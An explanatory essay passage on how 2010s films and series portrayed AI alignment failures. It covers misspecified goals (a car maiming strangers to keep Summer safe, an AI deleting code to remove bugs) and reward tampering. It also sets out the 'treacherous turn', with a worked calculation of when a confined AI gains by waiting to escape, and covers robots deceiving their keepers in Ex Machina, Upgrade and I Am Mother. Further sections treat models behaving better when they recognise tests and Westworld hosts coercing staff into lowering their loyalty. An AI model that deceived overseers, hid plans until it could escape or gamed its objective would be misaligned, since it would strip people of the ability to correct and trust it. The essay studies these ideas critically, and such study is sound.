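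The promise is a problem for Ninja, who owes a gangster 20 million rand and needs Chappie to rob an armoured van. He tells Chappie that stabbing people only puts them to sleep, rather than trying to persuade him that killing is acceptable. Chappie, who refuses to shoot anyone, is then willing to throw blades at them. Ninja gets round the promise about crime in a similar way, by saying that the cars he wants Chappie to take were stolen from him.

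Chappie still thinks killing is wrong, but he no longer knows which of his actions kill. The rebuilt Machine in *Person of Interest* had the same trouble when a muddled record made its friends look like threats. Checking only Chappie's values, by asking him whether he would ever kill a person, would miss the problem because he would honestly say no.

Ninja also uses Chappie's fear of death. According to Film Stories, Chappie's battery is fused into his body and has only five days of power left. Ninja promises that the money from the robbery will buy Chappie a new body. People in the AI risk debate usually discuss a machine's wish to stay switched on as a reason it might resist its owners. In *Chappie*, the same wish gives a criminal a way to control the machine.

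When Chappie finds out that Ninja lied about the body, he is ready to kill him. Later, after Tetravaal's other robot designer, Vincent Moore (Hugh Jackman), causes Yolandi's death, Chappie beats Moore nearly to death and then stops. He keeps his promise not to kill, but only in the narrowest sense, since Deon had surely hoped it would also keep him from this kind of violence.

Reviewers noticed how much Chappie's behaviour depends on the people around him. Den of Geek's *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp* calls him as vulnerable to his upbringing as any human child, and notes that only a few days with the gang turn him from a budding artist into an armed outlaw. Scientific American saw the beginnings of an argument about nature and nurture, but described Chappie as innocent and "intrinsically honest". The film presents much of his character as innate. He wants to please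 Deon and Yolandi as soon as he wakes up, without having been taught to care what they think.

The film also shows two ways of keeping robots under human control, and both fail because Vincent misuses them. He has designed a rival police robot, the MOOSE, which has no mind of its own and does whatever its human operator wants. He uses it to attack Deon, Chappie and the gang. He also steals the key that lets Tetravaal's engineers update the police robots and uses it to shut them all down, after which criminals take over the streets.

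Neill Blomkamp, who directed *Chappie*, was more interested in consciousness than in control. He set out to make a violent fairy tale about the meaning of consciousness, according to Gulf News' *‘Chappie’ director Blomkamp driven to taking risks*. In Young Post's *Sci-fi film Chappie examines the power of humanity*, he said he found it disturbing that an act of violence could destroy something as "pure and beautiful" as consciousness. On this view, the story is more about the danger people pose to Chappie than about the people he hurts.

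Discover's *The Revealingly Flawed AI of Chappie* criticised the science in *Chappie* and grouped it with other films in which consciousness appears as soon as somebody writes the right code. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Chappie' is jumbled and the movie's logic disintegrates* complained that the film was about neither the nature of consciousness nor the consequences of Deon's invention, and compared it to a warped version of *The Jungle Book*. That comparison may be fairer than it sounds, because a story about a child raised by wolves is a reasonable way to ask what a learning machine would pick up from bad company.

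Inverse drew a hopeful lesson from the film, that people should make robots more human. But Ninja and Vincent are human too, so a robot that learns from people needs some way to decide whom to copy, which Chappie mostly learns by being hurt.

### Comparing the three methods

Suppose a care home buys a robot to look after its residents. If the manager gives it the mission of preventing falls, it may keep everyone in bed. If she gives it a rule never to touch people against their wishes, it may stand by while a confused man walks towards the stairs. If it learns from the night staff, who find sedated residents easier to manage, it may learn to treat quietness as a sign of good care.

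She could combine the methods, since a rule against confining people would rule out the worst way of preventing falls. Combining methods could also have helped in the films. A working ban on harming life would have stopped Ultron, and a better education might have made Cleo care whether humanity survived. *Chappie* already combines an upbringing with a rule, but the combination fails because Ninja controls what Chappie believes, and a second safeguard helps less when the same lie can get round both.

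The methods also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. Once Ultron has escaped and made copies of himself, Stark has no way to give him a better mission. ROC made its protocols impossible to change, which kept criminals from altering them but also left the company with no way to deal with the evolved robots except to send assassins. Chappie is the easiest to correct. When he learns that Ninja has been lying to him, he changes his mind without being reprogrammed, although his first impulse is to kill Ninja.

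Weld told the Motion Picture Association that nobody had yet worked out how to program ethics, and that turning Asimov's laws into working code had proved difficult. Someone who teaches a robot doesn't have to define "harm" in advance, but Bostrom warned in Popular Science that a machine's makers must also build it to want to pursue our values, not just learn about them. Deon never faces this problem, because Chappie wants to be good from the beginning. Ultron knows far more about people than Chappie does, but this knowledge doesn't make him share their goals. Spader called him "a very dangerous child" and described him as very young but with a broad knowledge of history.

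## How did comedies and a detective series explain badly stated goals?

Two comedies and a detective series from the 2010s explained the problem of badly stated goals in plots that take only a few minutes. In the comedies, viewers know what the machine has been asked to do and can compare it with the result. Viewers of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* never hear how Stark defined peace, so they can only guess whether a badly stated goal caused the disaster.

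### Keeping Summer safe

*Rick and Morty* is an animated comedy about an inventor, Rick, and his grandson, Morty. In *The Ricks Must Be Crazy*, an episode from August 2015, they visit a parallel universe with Morty's sister, Summer. Rick's flying car won't start because a tiny civilisation he keeps inside the battery has stopped making electricity. He and Morty go into the battery to fix this. Rick leaves Summer in the car and tells the car to keep her safe.

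The table follows the plot summary in the Rick and Morty Wiki's article *The Ricks Must Be Crazy*. Summer adds each restriction after seeing what the car did without it.

| Instruction | Who is outside | The car's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Summer safe | An angry stranger | Cuts him to pieces |
| Don't kill him | The stranger's friend | Shoots him in the back with a weaker laser, paralysing him from the waist down |
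| Don't hurt anybody | Armed police | Produces a copy of an officer's dead son, who asks his father to leave the car alone and then melts |
| No more melting children | The army | Arranges a peace treaty between humans and the giant spiders that share their planet |

Rick tells the car only to keep Summer safe. In Russell's terms, the stranger's life is a variable that the objective leaves out, so the car sacrifices it for a small gain in her safety. Summer's first correction rules out killing the second man but not harming his legs.

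Her next correction fails in a different way. She tells the car not to hurt anybody, and it asks her to confirm a new rule, "no physical force". She says yes, although this rule is weaker than hers, since the car can hurt people without touching them. Checking with her was sensible, but the car checked only the rule, not its plan. If it had asked whether it could grow a copy of a policeman's dead child, she would surely have refused.

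The car understands what she would like, but this doesn't change what it is trying to do. When she complains, it replies in an imitation of her teenage slang that its function is to keep her safe, not happy.

The treaty is a good result, because the humans stop bombing the spiders and the spiders stop luring humans into their webs. But Summer discovers each missing rule only after somebody has suffered from its absence, which is a problem for any viewer who concludes that people can make a machine safe by adding rules until it behaves.

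Even the treaty has a side effect that nobody thought to rule out. Rick had been looking forward to this universe's ice cream, which he considers the best anywhere. When he gets some, it has flies in it, because the president has decreed that all ice cream is for all beings, "no matter how many legs". Rick blames Summer and insists that his car does nothing unless someone tells it to, which is true, but he gave it the first instruction.

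The writers don't seem to have started from the AI risk debate. According to the Rick and Morty Wiki, the idea came when Kari Wahlgren, the voice of the car, improvised some rude lines as a joke while recording another episode. The staff thought it would be funny to write a script in which the car talked back.

### Deleting the bugs

The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* follows Pied Piper, a start-up that compresses data with an algorithm by its founder, Richard Hendricks. By the last season, in 2019, the company is building PiperNet, a new internet that runs on people's phones. One of its engineers, Gilfoyle, has an AI called Son of Anton.

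In the second-to-last episode, the staff are working day and night to meet a deadline, so Gilfoyle asks the AI to help. He asks it to find cheap burgers for lunch, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef arrive at the office. He also asks it to debug some code, and it deletes the code. In *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you're not careful*, Morrow quotes Gilfoyle's explanation that the AI may have decided to remove the bugs by removing all the software, which Gilfoyle calls "technically and statistically correct".

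Gilfoyle's second request requires the AI to return a program with as few bugs as possible. An empty program has zero bugs because it has no code that could be wrong, and no program can have fewer. A flawless repair would also leave zero bugs, but deleting everything is much less work.

Suppose the original program has 10,000 lines, 50 features and 40 bugs, and the AI can do one of three things:

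| Action | Bugs left | Features missing | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Repair it carefully | 3 | 0 | 200 |

If only bugs count, deletion scores 0 and the repair scores 3, so the AI chooses deletion. Gilfoyle could add a penalty for missing features, *M*(*p*), and ask the AI to minimise *B*(*p*) + *M*(*p*). Deletion then scores 50 and the repair scores 3, so the AI repairs the program. But if the last three bugs are all in one feature, the AI can lower the score to 1 by deleting that feature. To prevent this, Gilfoyle could count each missing feature as ten bugs. The right number depends on how much users need the feature, which the AI cannot find out by counting bugs.

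Gilfoyle could also penalize every change to the program. If each changed line adds 0.01 to the score, leaving the program alone scores 40, deleting it scores 100 and repairing it scores 5. The penalty discourages drastic changes even if he has forgotten to list what he wants to keep. If he sets it too high, though, the AI becomes useless. At 0.2 a line, the repair scores 43, so the AI does better by leaving all 40 bugs in place.

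The lunch order may have gone wrong in much the same way. Suppose a café sells burgers for $8 each, while a wholesaler sells quarter-pound patties for 50 cents each but only in lots of 16,000. Lunch for fifty people would cost $400 from the café and $8,000 from the wholesaler. If "cheap" means the lowest price per burger, the wholesaler is cheaper, and its minimum order weighs 4,000 pounds. Gilfoyle presumably wanted a low total bill and burgers that were already cooked.

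Gilfoyle admits that he is guessing why the AI deleted the code, because a neural network is "sort of a black box". In the comments on The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019), a reader objected that an AI would be pretty useless if nobody could debug it. Another replied that a neural network's choices come from thousands of weighted averages, which are hard to trace. The cause matters because a better formula would protect Gilfoyle's software only if the AI deleted the code by following the bad one, and not through some other error.

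### Sabotaging a successful product

Richard bans the AI from company work, but PiperNet soon breaks down at a festival in the Nevada desert, and in desperation he combines it with a version of Son of Anton. Dinesh, another engineer, says this is like having a robot change your tyre while you are driving on the freeway. Drones swoop at the crowd and the power goes out, but the network comes back working better than before.

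In the finale, Pied Piper is days from launching PiperNet to hundreds of millions of people. Richard's colleague Monica gives him a framed enlargement of a text message he once sent her. According to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* (2019), he notices that it ends with three full stops, although he typed four. PiperNet has compressed the message, so it must have bypassed the encryption. It will keep learning until it can bypass all encryption.

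Breaking encryption helps a network that is supposed to compress data. Compression works by finding patterns. A thousand copies of the letter A can be stored as a short instruction to repeat it, but a thousand random letters have to be stored almost in full. Well-encrypted messages look random, so a system can shrink them much further if it decrypts them first. Breaking encryption is therefore an instrumental goal for PiperNet, which does it to compress data and not to learn anyone's secrets. Richard had set out to build a private internet, but his network's objective doesn't include privacy.

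The team decides to ruin the launch so badly that the company can never recover, because cancelling it would leave a working product that other people would have every reason to finish. Dinesh is greedy and knows he will try to stop them, so he asks the others to take away his access to the system. He restricts himself as a careful engineer might restrict an AI, while he still wants to do the right thing.

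The plan nearly fails when two employees who don't know about it repair the sabotage, and Dinesh has to help after all. The network then gives off a tone that rats can hear but people can't, and rats overrun the streets. Pied Piper becomes a joke, and hardly anyone suspects the failure was deliberate.

The script makes the decision easier than it would be in real life, because Gilfoyle's prediction of what PiperNet will do is correct. A real company would have only a missing full stop as evidence, and people would argue about what it meant with a fortune at stake. Even in the story, the sacrifice may not have been enough, because ten years later Richard turns out to have kept a copy on a flash drive that he can't find.

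### What the jokes leave out

Comedy has an advantage in explaining misspecified goals because people already know jokes about servants who take orders literally. To find the beef delivery funny, viewers have to see both what Gilfoyle wanted and how the AI could have interpreted his request, so they understand the basic problem without a lecture. The joke also works best without malice, because if Son of Anton had sent the meat to annoy Gilfoyle, the joke would be about revenge rather than a misread request.

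But the jokes make the problem look easier to fix than it may be. Pied Piper can get rid of the meat, rewrite the code and stop using the AI. In *Rick and Morty* people are killed and injured, but the tone stays light, and one of the soldiers thinks peace with the spiders is worth one man's death and another's paralysis.

The machines are also unusually obedient. Each of Summer's restrictions takes away one of the car's ways of protecting her, so a car that cared only about her safety would have good reason to ignore them. The car tells her that it could easily destroy the army and complains that she is making its job difficult, but it still obeys. The writers have in effect made it corrigible. Summer can improve her instructions by trial and error only because the car lets her, and if it had locked her out of its controls, she would have had no second attempt.

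### Bella's button

*Elementary*, a CBS series about a modern Sherlock Holmes in New York, is more explicit about why a machine might resist. Its episode "Bella" aired in November 2014, the month of Lanier and Russell's exchange on Edge. Holmes (Jonny Lee Miller) investigates the theft of an AI program called Bella, but he is much more interested in proving that it can't think. Bella speaks through a plastic doll, and Den of Geek's *Elementary season 3 episode 4 review* praised Miller for making his scenes with the doll riveting.

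Bella's makers keep it on a computer with no internet connection. They say it has asked for one, although nothing in its programming accounts for the request. Then its creator, Edwin Borstein, dies in front of the screen after flashing images give him an epileptic seizure. The detectives have to consider whether Bella killed him for refusing to connect it.

Mason, a young computer expert, explains why a machine might do that. He describes a computer with a big red button that people press whenever it solves a problem. Its makers have programmed it to want the button pressed, and at first this makes it work hard. Later it realises that it would get more presses from a person who did nothing but press the button, and even more from a machine. If it can get onto a network, it can take control of other devices to arrange this. Humans are then the main threat to the button, so it has a reason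 to get rid of them.

Gilfoyle could have improved his formula by adding what he had left out, but the makers of Mason's computer could define a good solution perfectly and still have a problem. The machine's goal is to get the button pressed, and the press is only their signal that it has done well. Similarly, if an automatic bug counter scored Gilfoyle's AI, the AI could tamper with the counter instead of fixing the program.

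Mason's argument escalates quickly at the end, as another character remarks. Before killing everyone, a machine would need to replace the people who keep its electricity running. The argument also depends on the machine being able to think and to reach a network, and Bella can't reach one. But it doesn't require the machine to hate people, so it is odd that Mason also says everybody knows intelligent machines will one day evolve to hate us, and quotes *The Terminator*.

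The killer turns out to be Isaac Pike, a professor linked to the fictional Existential Threat Research Association (ETRA), who believes that AI could wipe out humanity. He thinks warnings about AI sound outlandish, while people who warn about climate change can point to real disasters, so a death apparently caused by an AI would get the attention that arguments had not. The A.V. Club article *Elementary* says that a virus hidden in death metal music produced the images and made Bella look guilty. Pike's assistant confesses to protect him.

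Pike thinks the survival of the species justifies compromising his values. He makes the same kind of mistake as the car by pursuing one goal and disregarding Borstein's life. His plan is also bad for his own cause, because if anyone exposes it, people will have good reason to distrust everything ETRA says about AI. Like *Transcendence*, the episode makes an opponent of AI the murderer, but it explains his fears much better.

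Holmes threatens to report Pike's brother for using heroin unless Pike confesses. Pike refuses, because he has looked into Holmes's own history of addiction and doesn't believe he is ruthless enough to do it. At the end, Holmes asks Bella what he should do, and it answers that it doesn't understand and needs more information, as it has to most of his questions. SpoilerTV's *Elementary Episode 3.04* (2014) points out that viewers never learn whether Bella is a real AI.

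### How LessWrong judged the episode

Viewers on LessWrong were mostly pleased. In *TV's "Elementary" Tackles Friendly AI and X-Risk*, the user pjeby called the episode fairly even-handed and thought Bella was one of the least humanlike AIs in fiction. It could never have passed as a person but was still a believable murder suspect. Another viewer liked that the intelligent characters found the worries about AI extreme but not mad.

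Users disagreed mainly about what ordinary viewers would learn. One pointed out clichés, including Mason's line about hatred and the request that Bella's programming couldn't explain. Pjeby read the request as behaviour that nobody had asked for, not as magic, and thought the button story gave a sound reason for what people would see as hostility. But pjeby conceded that perhaps only people who already knew the arguments could follow them in the episode. Another user thought it was stupid of the characters to discuss why an AI might kill people in front of Bella.

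They also argued about where the ideas came from. One user wondered whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and the founder of LessWrong, had made his ideas mainstream after promoting them for seven years. Another asked whether the episode was due to him, and someone replied that science fiction writers such as Charles Stross and Greg Egan had also written about AI and the singularity. One viewer and two friends thought ETRA was a mixture of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Pike a cross between Yudkowsky and Hawking. Pjeby didn't think the episode intended any resemblance to real groups or people.

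Nobody in the discussion produced an interview or a script note to settle the question. The A.V. Club's reviewer assumed, based on the amount of explanation in the early scenes, that the writer, Craig Sweeny, and his colleagues had done a lot of research. Mason says the button story came from an AI conference, which suggests that the writers had found a technical source but doesn't identify it. They had certainly noticed another television series, *Person of Interest*. SpoilerTV spotted its map of New York, or a very close copy, on a screen in the background of one scene.

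## How did films portray machines that hide their plans?

Rick's car and Son of Anton make mistakes that people can see and respond to. Summer, for example, adds a rule after seeing what the car did to the stranger. People don't get this chance when a machine hides its plans. Three films of the decade are about such machines: *Ex Machina* (2015), *Upgrade* (2018) and *I Am Mother* (2019). Samaritan, in *Person of Interest*, hides its rule from the public, but the machines in these films deceive the people closest to them. Each film can be judged by what its machine wants, what people can observe of it, how it gains their trust, and when the viewer learns the truth.

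### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that makers could not ensure an AI was safe by confining it, watching how it behaved, and releasing it once it had been friendly for long enough. An AI with unwanted aims would also have a reason to be friendly while confined, because its makers would change it or switch it off if it showed what it wanted. It would do better to cooperate until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called its change in behavior at that point the "treacherous turn".

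Suppose an AI that tries to break out today has a 10% chance of success and will be deleted if it fails. After a year of good behaviour, its makers will have relaxed and the chance will be 90%. If the AI has a 50% chance of surviving the year unaltered, waiting gives it a 45% chance overall, so it waits. But if its makers are going to delete it tomorrow, it gains nothing by waiting and should try today.

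This is strategic deception, so the makers learn very little from the year of good behaviour. They would discover the danger only if the AI misjudged its chances or wrongly thought nobody was watching.

Bostrom also described a version that begins without deception. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might at first do this by being helpful. Once it is clever enough, it realises that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, and earlier tests would have found no hidden plan because none existed yet.

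The argument applies only to a system that has aims beyond its current task, understands its own situation and can hide a plan. A system without these traits might still do harm, but people could see it doing so.

### What Nathan was testing

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), the head of a search engine company, invites a young programmer, Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson), to his remote house for a week. Caleb believes he has won a staff lottery. Nathan has built a robot called Ava (Alicia Vikander), whom he keeps locked in her rooms, and he wants Caleb to find out whether she is conscious.

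In a Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Caleb objects that he can see Ava is a robot. Nathan replies that she would pass easily if he hid her, and that he wants to know whether Caleb will feel she is conscious even knowing she is a robot. In NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), Garland called this test "a sort of post-Turing test".

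Caleb's test of Ava is also a cover story. On the last day, according to Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan tells Caleb that Ava was "a rat in a maze" and that Caleb was her one way out. To escape, she would have to use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy. Nathan had picked Caleb based on his internet searches, which showed a decent man with no family and no girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Ava's face was designed to match his taste in pornography, Nathan doesn't deny it.

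Nathan watches the sessions on camera, but Ava can cut the power by reversing the current through her charging plates. During a cut in her second session with Caleb, she tells him not to trust Nathan. Caleb later wonders whether Nathan arranges the cuts to see how he and Ava act when they think they are alone. Ava admits that she causes them, "So we can see how we behave when we're unobserved." Caleb takes what she says with the cameras off as her real opinion. But he is still watching her, and he is the person she most needs to convince.

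Ava also reads Caleb far better than he reads her. She notices tiny changes in his expression, and when she tests him in the fifth session, she catches him lying about his favourite colour. She asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and why anyone should have the power to switch her off. Nathan then tells Caleb that he will use Ava in building the next model and that she will lose her memories. Caleb warns her that this is the same as killing her, so she now has a deadline and no reason to wait for a better chance.

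Caleb and Ava agree during a power cut that he will get Nathan drunk, take his keycard and reprogram the locks. Nathan overhears them through a battery-powered camera hidden in Ava's room. He stays sober and thinks he has stopped the plan. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan was listening and had reprogrammed the locks the day before, so the doors open at the next power cut instead of sealing. Kyoko, Nathan's servant and another of his robots, stabs him, and Ava kills him. Ava then covers her body with artificial skin from older robots and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

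In *Ex Machina*, Ava could pass Nathan's test only by getting somebody to let her out, so complete success meant that her confinement had failed. A bank would make the same mistake if it tested a burglar on its real vault with the money inside. Nathan could have given Caleb access to locks that controlled nothing and learned just as much from watching him change them. Instead, he relied on discovering the plan in time.

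Even a safer version of the test would not have shown whether Ava should be released, because everything on Nathan's list is an ability. By passing, Ava showed that she could work out what Caleb felt and use it, but not that she would care what happened to him afterwards.

The test also leaves doubt about whether Ava has a mind. Caleb points out early on that playing against a chess computer can show whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows what chess is. Bright Lights Film Journal raises a similar doubt about whether Ava truly wants to escape or is only playing the game Nathan programmed her to play. The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat Ava, but it doesn't affect Caleb's chances of getting out of the house.

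### Is Ava a manipulator or a prisoner?

The main argument for seeing Ava as a manipulator is how she treats Caleb, who took great risks to help her. The BFI (British Film Institute) review says that several people are manipulating him and that Ava has her own agenda, as Nathan does. Film Inquiry's *Fantasy Science Pt. 2* calls it frightening when she leaves him to die, but also says she behaved "exactly as any human prisoner would have".

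When an interviewer suggested that Ava was to some extent the villain of *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland replied that she was the hero. "She's a prisoner and she's trying to escape," he told Tangcay (2015), in *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina*. He had been on her side since before she appeared in the script, and he thought the other characters had given her reason not to rely on them. He told NPR that the film's anxiety was directed at the humans and that he had made it more "in defense of artificial intelligence".

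Garland also cut a scene that might have turned viewers against Ava. As she talked to the helicopter pilot, the film would have switched to her point of view, with pulses in place of sound. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, Isaac recalls that this was when you would think, "Oh she was lying!" He adds that she might still be conscious in a way very different from ours. Garland explained in 2020 that people already tended to see Ava as "just a cold bad robot", and the scene would have encouraged that view. He disliked the idea that she has no empathy. She shows none for Caleb but may have some for Kyoko.

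Another shot, which Garland kept, shows Ava smiling when she is alone. Bleeding Cool quotes him as saying that this shot was his answer to whether she is conscious. The smile is better evidence of consciousness than anything she does in front of Caleb, because she can't be using it to win him over. It would still be weak evidence in a real robot, which might smile out of habit after practising on people.

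The two readings are compatible, since a prisoner with every right to leave may also manipulate the person holding the key. Garland's defence bears on whether Ava was entitled to escape, but Caleb also needed to know whether he could safely help her. She had a practical reason to leave him behind, because he knew she was a robot and could have told people.

### How STEM obtains permission in Upgrade

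Leigh Whannell, who wrote and directed *Upgrade*, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that the story began with an image of a quadriplegic whose body is moved by a chip. Grey Trace (Logan Marshall-Green) is a mechanic who dislikes modern technology. His self-driving car crashes, and four men kill his wife, Asha, and shoot him in the neck, paralysing him. After Grey attempts suicide, the inventor Eron Keen offers him an implant called STEM that can work his limbs. Soon after the operation, STEM starts talking to Grey and offers to help him find the killers.

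STEM wants a human body for itself. It has controlled Eron for years and made him hire the attackers. According to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously* (2018), it also gave Eron the words that persuaded Grey to accept the implant. Grey is therefore grateful to STEM for treating an injury that it caused. He then agrees to one thing after another:

| What Grey agrees to | Why he agrees | What STEM hasn't told him |
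|---|---|---|
| The implant | He is paralysed and suicidal | It arranged the attack |
| Letting STEM fight Serk, one of the attackers | He is losing badly | It wants the attackers dead because they could lead people to Eron |
| Letting STEM torture Tolan, another attacker | He wants the leader's name | It is trying to break his mind |
| Having a hacker remove STEM's input guard | Eron is shutting STEM down, and Grey would be paralysed again | It will no longer need his permission |

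Grey can refuse each time STEM asks to control his body, and at first STEM does hand control back. The blogger bobcanada92 (2018) recounts that STEM returns Grey's body after killing Serk, and Grey vomits at what he has just done. The requirement to ask is a weak safeguard, even though it leaves every decision with a person. STEM controls what that person knows and how desperate he is, and it uses the last permission to abolish the requirement.

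Few other people are in a position to notice STEM's plan. Eron can track where Grey goes, but STEM controls him. Grey has signed an agreement to pretend that he is still paralysed, so Cortez, the detective on the case, at first has no reason to suspect him. Birth.Movies.Death. compares STEM to an abusive friend who uses the high points of a relationship to hide his manipulation, and notes that Grey never seeks help. The agreement gives him a reason not to. Someone who knew about STEM but didn't depend on it to walk might have asked why everyone it investigated died.

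Viewers learn the truth near the end, when Eron confesses and STEM kills him. Grey fights for control of his body, but his mind retreats into a dream in which he wakes in a hospital bed, able to move, with Asha alive beside him. STEM, now in full control of his body, kills Cortez and walks away.

Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* asks why STEM didn't have Eron install it so that it could act without Grey's permission, and why Eron didn't break the chip on the operating table. A partial answer to the first question is that STEM needs Grey to collapse, and he may feel guiltier about killings he has agreed to. But STEM could probably have horrified him just as much by moving his hands without asking. The permissions make the story more frightening, but it isn't clear that STEM gains anything from them.

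### Mother's experiment

*I Am Mother* begins in a bunker after an extinction event. A robot called Mother (voiced by Rose Byrne) grows a girl from a stored embryo and raises her. The girl, known only as Daughter (Clara Rugaard), is a teenager for most of the film. She studies for an ethics exam, and she has never been outside because Mother says the world is contaminated.

Daughter has good reason to trust Mother, who has looked after her all her life, but she has nobody to compare Mother with and cannot check what Mother says about the outside world. Then a wounded woman (Hilary Swank) arrives at the airlock. She says there is no contamination and that robots like Mother hunt people. Daughter examines the evidence and finds that somebody else's weapon wounded the woman. She also discovers that she is Mother's third child and that Mother killed the second for failing the exam.

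She escapes with the woman, finds no future for herself in a wasteland full of robots, and goes back. Mother then reveals that she is the AI controlling all the robots, both in the bunker and outside, and that she started the extinction herself. She had become convinced that humanity would destroy itself unless somebody raised a new generation with better ethics.

Mother's treacherous turn took place before *I Am Mother* begins, and Daughter grows up in the world it produced. Mother wants humanity to flourish as a species, but by a standard that she chose and that nobody alive at the time had a chance to reject. This fits Bostrom's argument well, since an aim can be unwanted without being hateful.

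*I Am Mother* also reverses the usual test, in which a human examines a machine. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan keeps replacing his robots with better models, and in *Person of Interest*, Finch destroys 42 versions of the Machine before he keeps one. Mother, a robot, tests human children and destroys those who fail. Like Ava, Nathan's latest robot, Daughter is confined and starts to hide things from her examiner, first a woman from outside and then her plan to leave.

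Daughter asks Mother to trust her to raise her new brother and the other embryos alone. Mother agrees and lets Daughter shoot her robot body. Mother loses almost nothing by seeming to accept that a person should switch her off, because she still controls every other robot. She soon finds the woman through one of them and tells her that she was allowed to live only because she served a purpose, and that she no longer has one. Mother may have planned the woman's visit as part of Daughter's exam.

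### Where the films depart from the argument

| | Ava | STEM | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To leave the house | A human body of its own | A better humanity, by her standard |
| What people can observe | Her sessions, and later the power cuts too | Where Grey goes and what it tells him | How she treats Daughter, but nothing outside |
| How it gains trust | Confides in Caleb and seems to love him | Restores movement and asks permission | Raises Daughter from birth |
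| When viewers learn the truth | When she abandons Caleb | In the last scenes | In stages, most of it after Daughter returns |

All three machines behave well towards the person they need until they can do without that person's trust, as Bostrom's argument predicts. Viewers mostly know only what Caleb, Grey and Daughter know, so they make much the same mistakes. *Ex Machina* is the fairest of the three to its audience, because Nathan tells Caleb before the escape that Ava may only be pretending to like him.

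The films are a more doubtful guide to how an AI would win trust. In Ex Machina, Ava's sessions with Caleb, which Scientific American called "seductive cerebral combat", depend on a face and body that Nathan designed to attract him. A viewer might conclude that an AI without a pretty face would be easy to resist. Bostrom's AI wins trust by doing good work, which doesn't require a body. STEM in Upgrade is closer to this, since Grey relies on it mainly because it lets him walk.

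Cruelty isn't part of the argument either. An AI that only wanted to avoid discovery would do better to leave no bodies. STEM tortures Tolan for the name of the attackers' leader, even though it arranged the attack and presumably already knew the name. The film's explanation is that STEM planned to break Grey's mind.

STEM and Mother also seem to foresee almost everything. The attackers have to paralyse Grey without killing him, and he has to accept the implant, want revenge, trust the voice in his head and go mad at the right time. If a plan needs eight things to go right and each has an 80% chance, it works only about 17% of the time. STEM can improve its odds by adjusting as it goes, but a capable schemer would look for a plan with fewer steps. In *I Am Mother*, Mother may even have wanted Daughter to rebel. If so, nothing either of them does could show that the plan had failed, which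 makes the story hard to use as an example of anything people could watch for.

SF Encyclopedia makes a different complaint about *Ex Machina*, that it treats AIs as standalone beings who are "just like folk but faster". Nathan built Ava's mind from the data of a worldwide search engine, yet she escapes by walking out a door, as a person would. A real program might copy itself to another computer while its makers could still see the original in its room.

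Researchers testing real AI models have since faced a milder version of Nathan's problem with the cameras. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the more aware models were of being tested, the fewer hidden, forbidden actions they took. Anthropic reported the same year that one of its models behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

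These findings don't show that any of the models was waiting for a chance to escape. Drivers slow down for speed cameras without any long-term plan, and a model may likewise have learned to behave well in certain situations. But a good result in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Researchers can try to make their tests harder to recognise, as Nathan did with his battery-powered camera. That camera showed him more than the others had, but Caleb had already guessed that Nathan was watching.

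## What does Westworld show about editing, updating and predicting minds?

The theme park staff in *Westworld* lose control of their robots even though they can read a robot's next words on a tablet, adjust its personality, wipe its memory and freeze it with a spoken command. They have much more power over the robots than Nathan has over Ava in *Ex Machina*, where he can watch her but has to guess what she is planning.

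Jonathan Nolan, who had created *Person of Interest*, and his wife, Lisa Joy, adapted the HBO series *Westworld* (2016 to 2022) from a 1973 film by Michael Crichton. In the 2050s, the company Delos runs a Wild West park where rich visitors, called guests, do whatever they like to lifelike androids, called hosts. Each host repeats a daily storyline, or loop. When a guest kills a host, technicians repair its body and erase its memory.

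In the third season, the story moves to the outside world, where a computer also keeps people on loops. According to The Independent's *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People* (2020), Nolan and Joy pitched this season to HBO as they left the meeting where they had pitched the first episode.

### Maeve's control panel

Maeve Millay (Thandiwe Newton) runs the park's saloon, which is also a brothel. Once she starts remembering things the staff have erased, she provokes guests into killing her so she will wake up in the repair workshop. Felix, a technician there, tells her that everything she does is programmed. According to The Mary Sue's *Westworld's “The Adversary” Brings Us More Maeve, More Daddy Issues*, she refuses to believe him, so he connects her to his tablet, and she sees her own dialogue on the screen. She tries to think of something to say that isn't on it, and shuts down.

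Felix restarts her. When his colleague Sylvester threatens to report them, Maeve holds a scalpel to his neck. Sylvester insists that she can't hurt anyone, but he is too frightened to rely on that. She then makes the two men open the panel that sets her character traits. According to the critic Cranmer, she has them lower her loyalty and pain sensitivity, and raise her "bulk apperception", roughly her general intelligence, to the maximum.

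Maeve, a host, makes two technicians, Felix and Sylvester, raise her intelligence and lower her loyalty. An AI with almost any goal would have reason to want these changes, since they make it more capable and less obedient. The control panel the technicians use was meant to let Delos correct its hosts, but anyone who can frighten a technician can use it just as well. Nobody else has to approve the changes, and Felix and Sylvester could lose their jobs if they reported them. Delos could have made this much harder by requiring a second department to approve any cut in a host's loyalty.

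The park's other controls have weaknesses too:

| Control | Purpose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loop | Keeps a host in its storyline | Maeve leaves hers by getting herself killed |
| Voice commands | Freeze a host at once | Some of the oldest hosts obey only Robert Ford, the park's creator |
| Memory wipe | Stops hosts from remembering what guests did | It blocks access to memories without destroying them |
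| Trait settings | Suit each host to its role | Anyone with a tablet and access can change them |
| Ban on harm | Protects guests | Somebody rewrites the hosts' basic rules |

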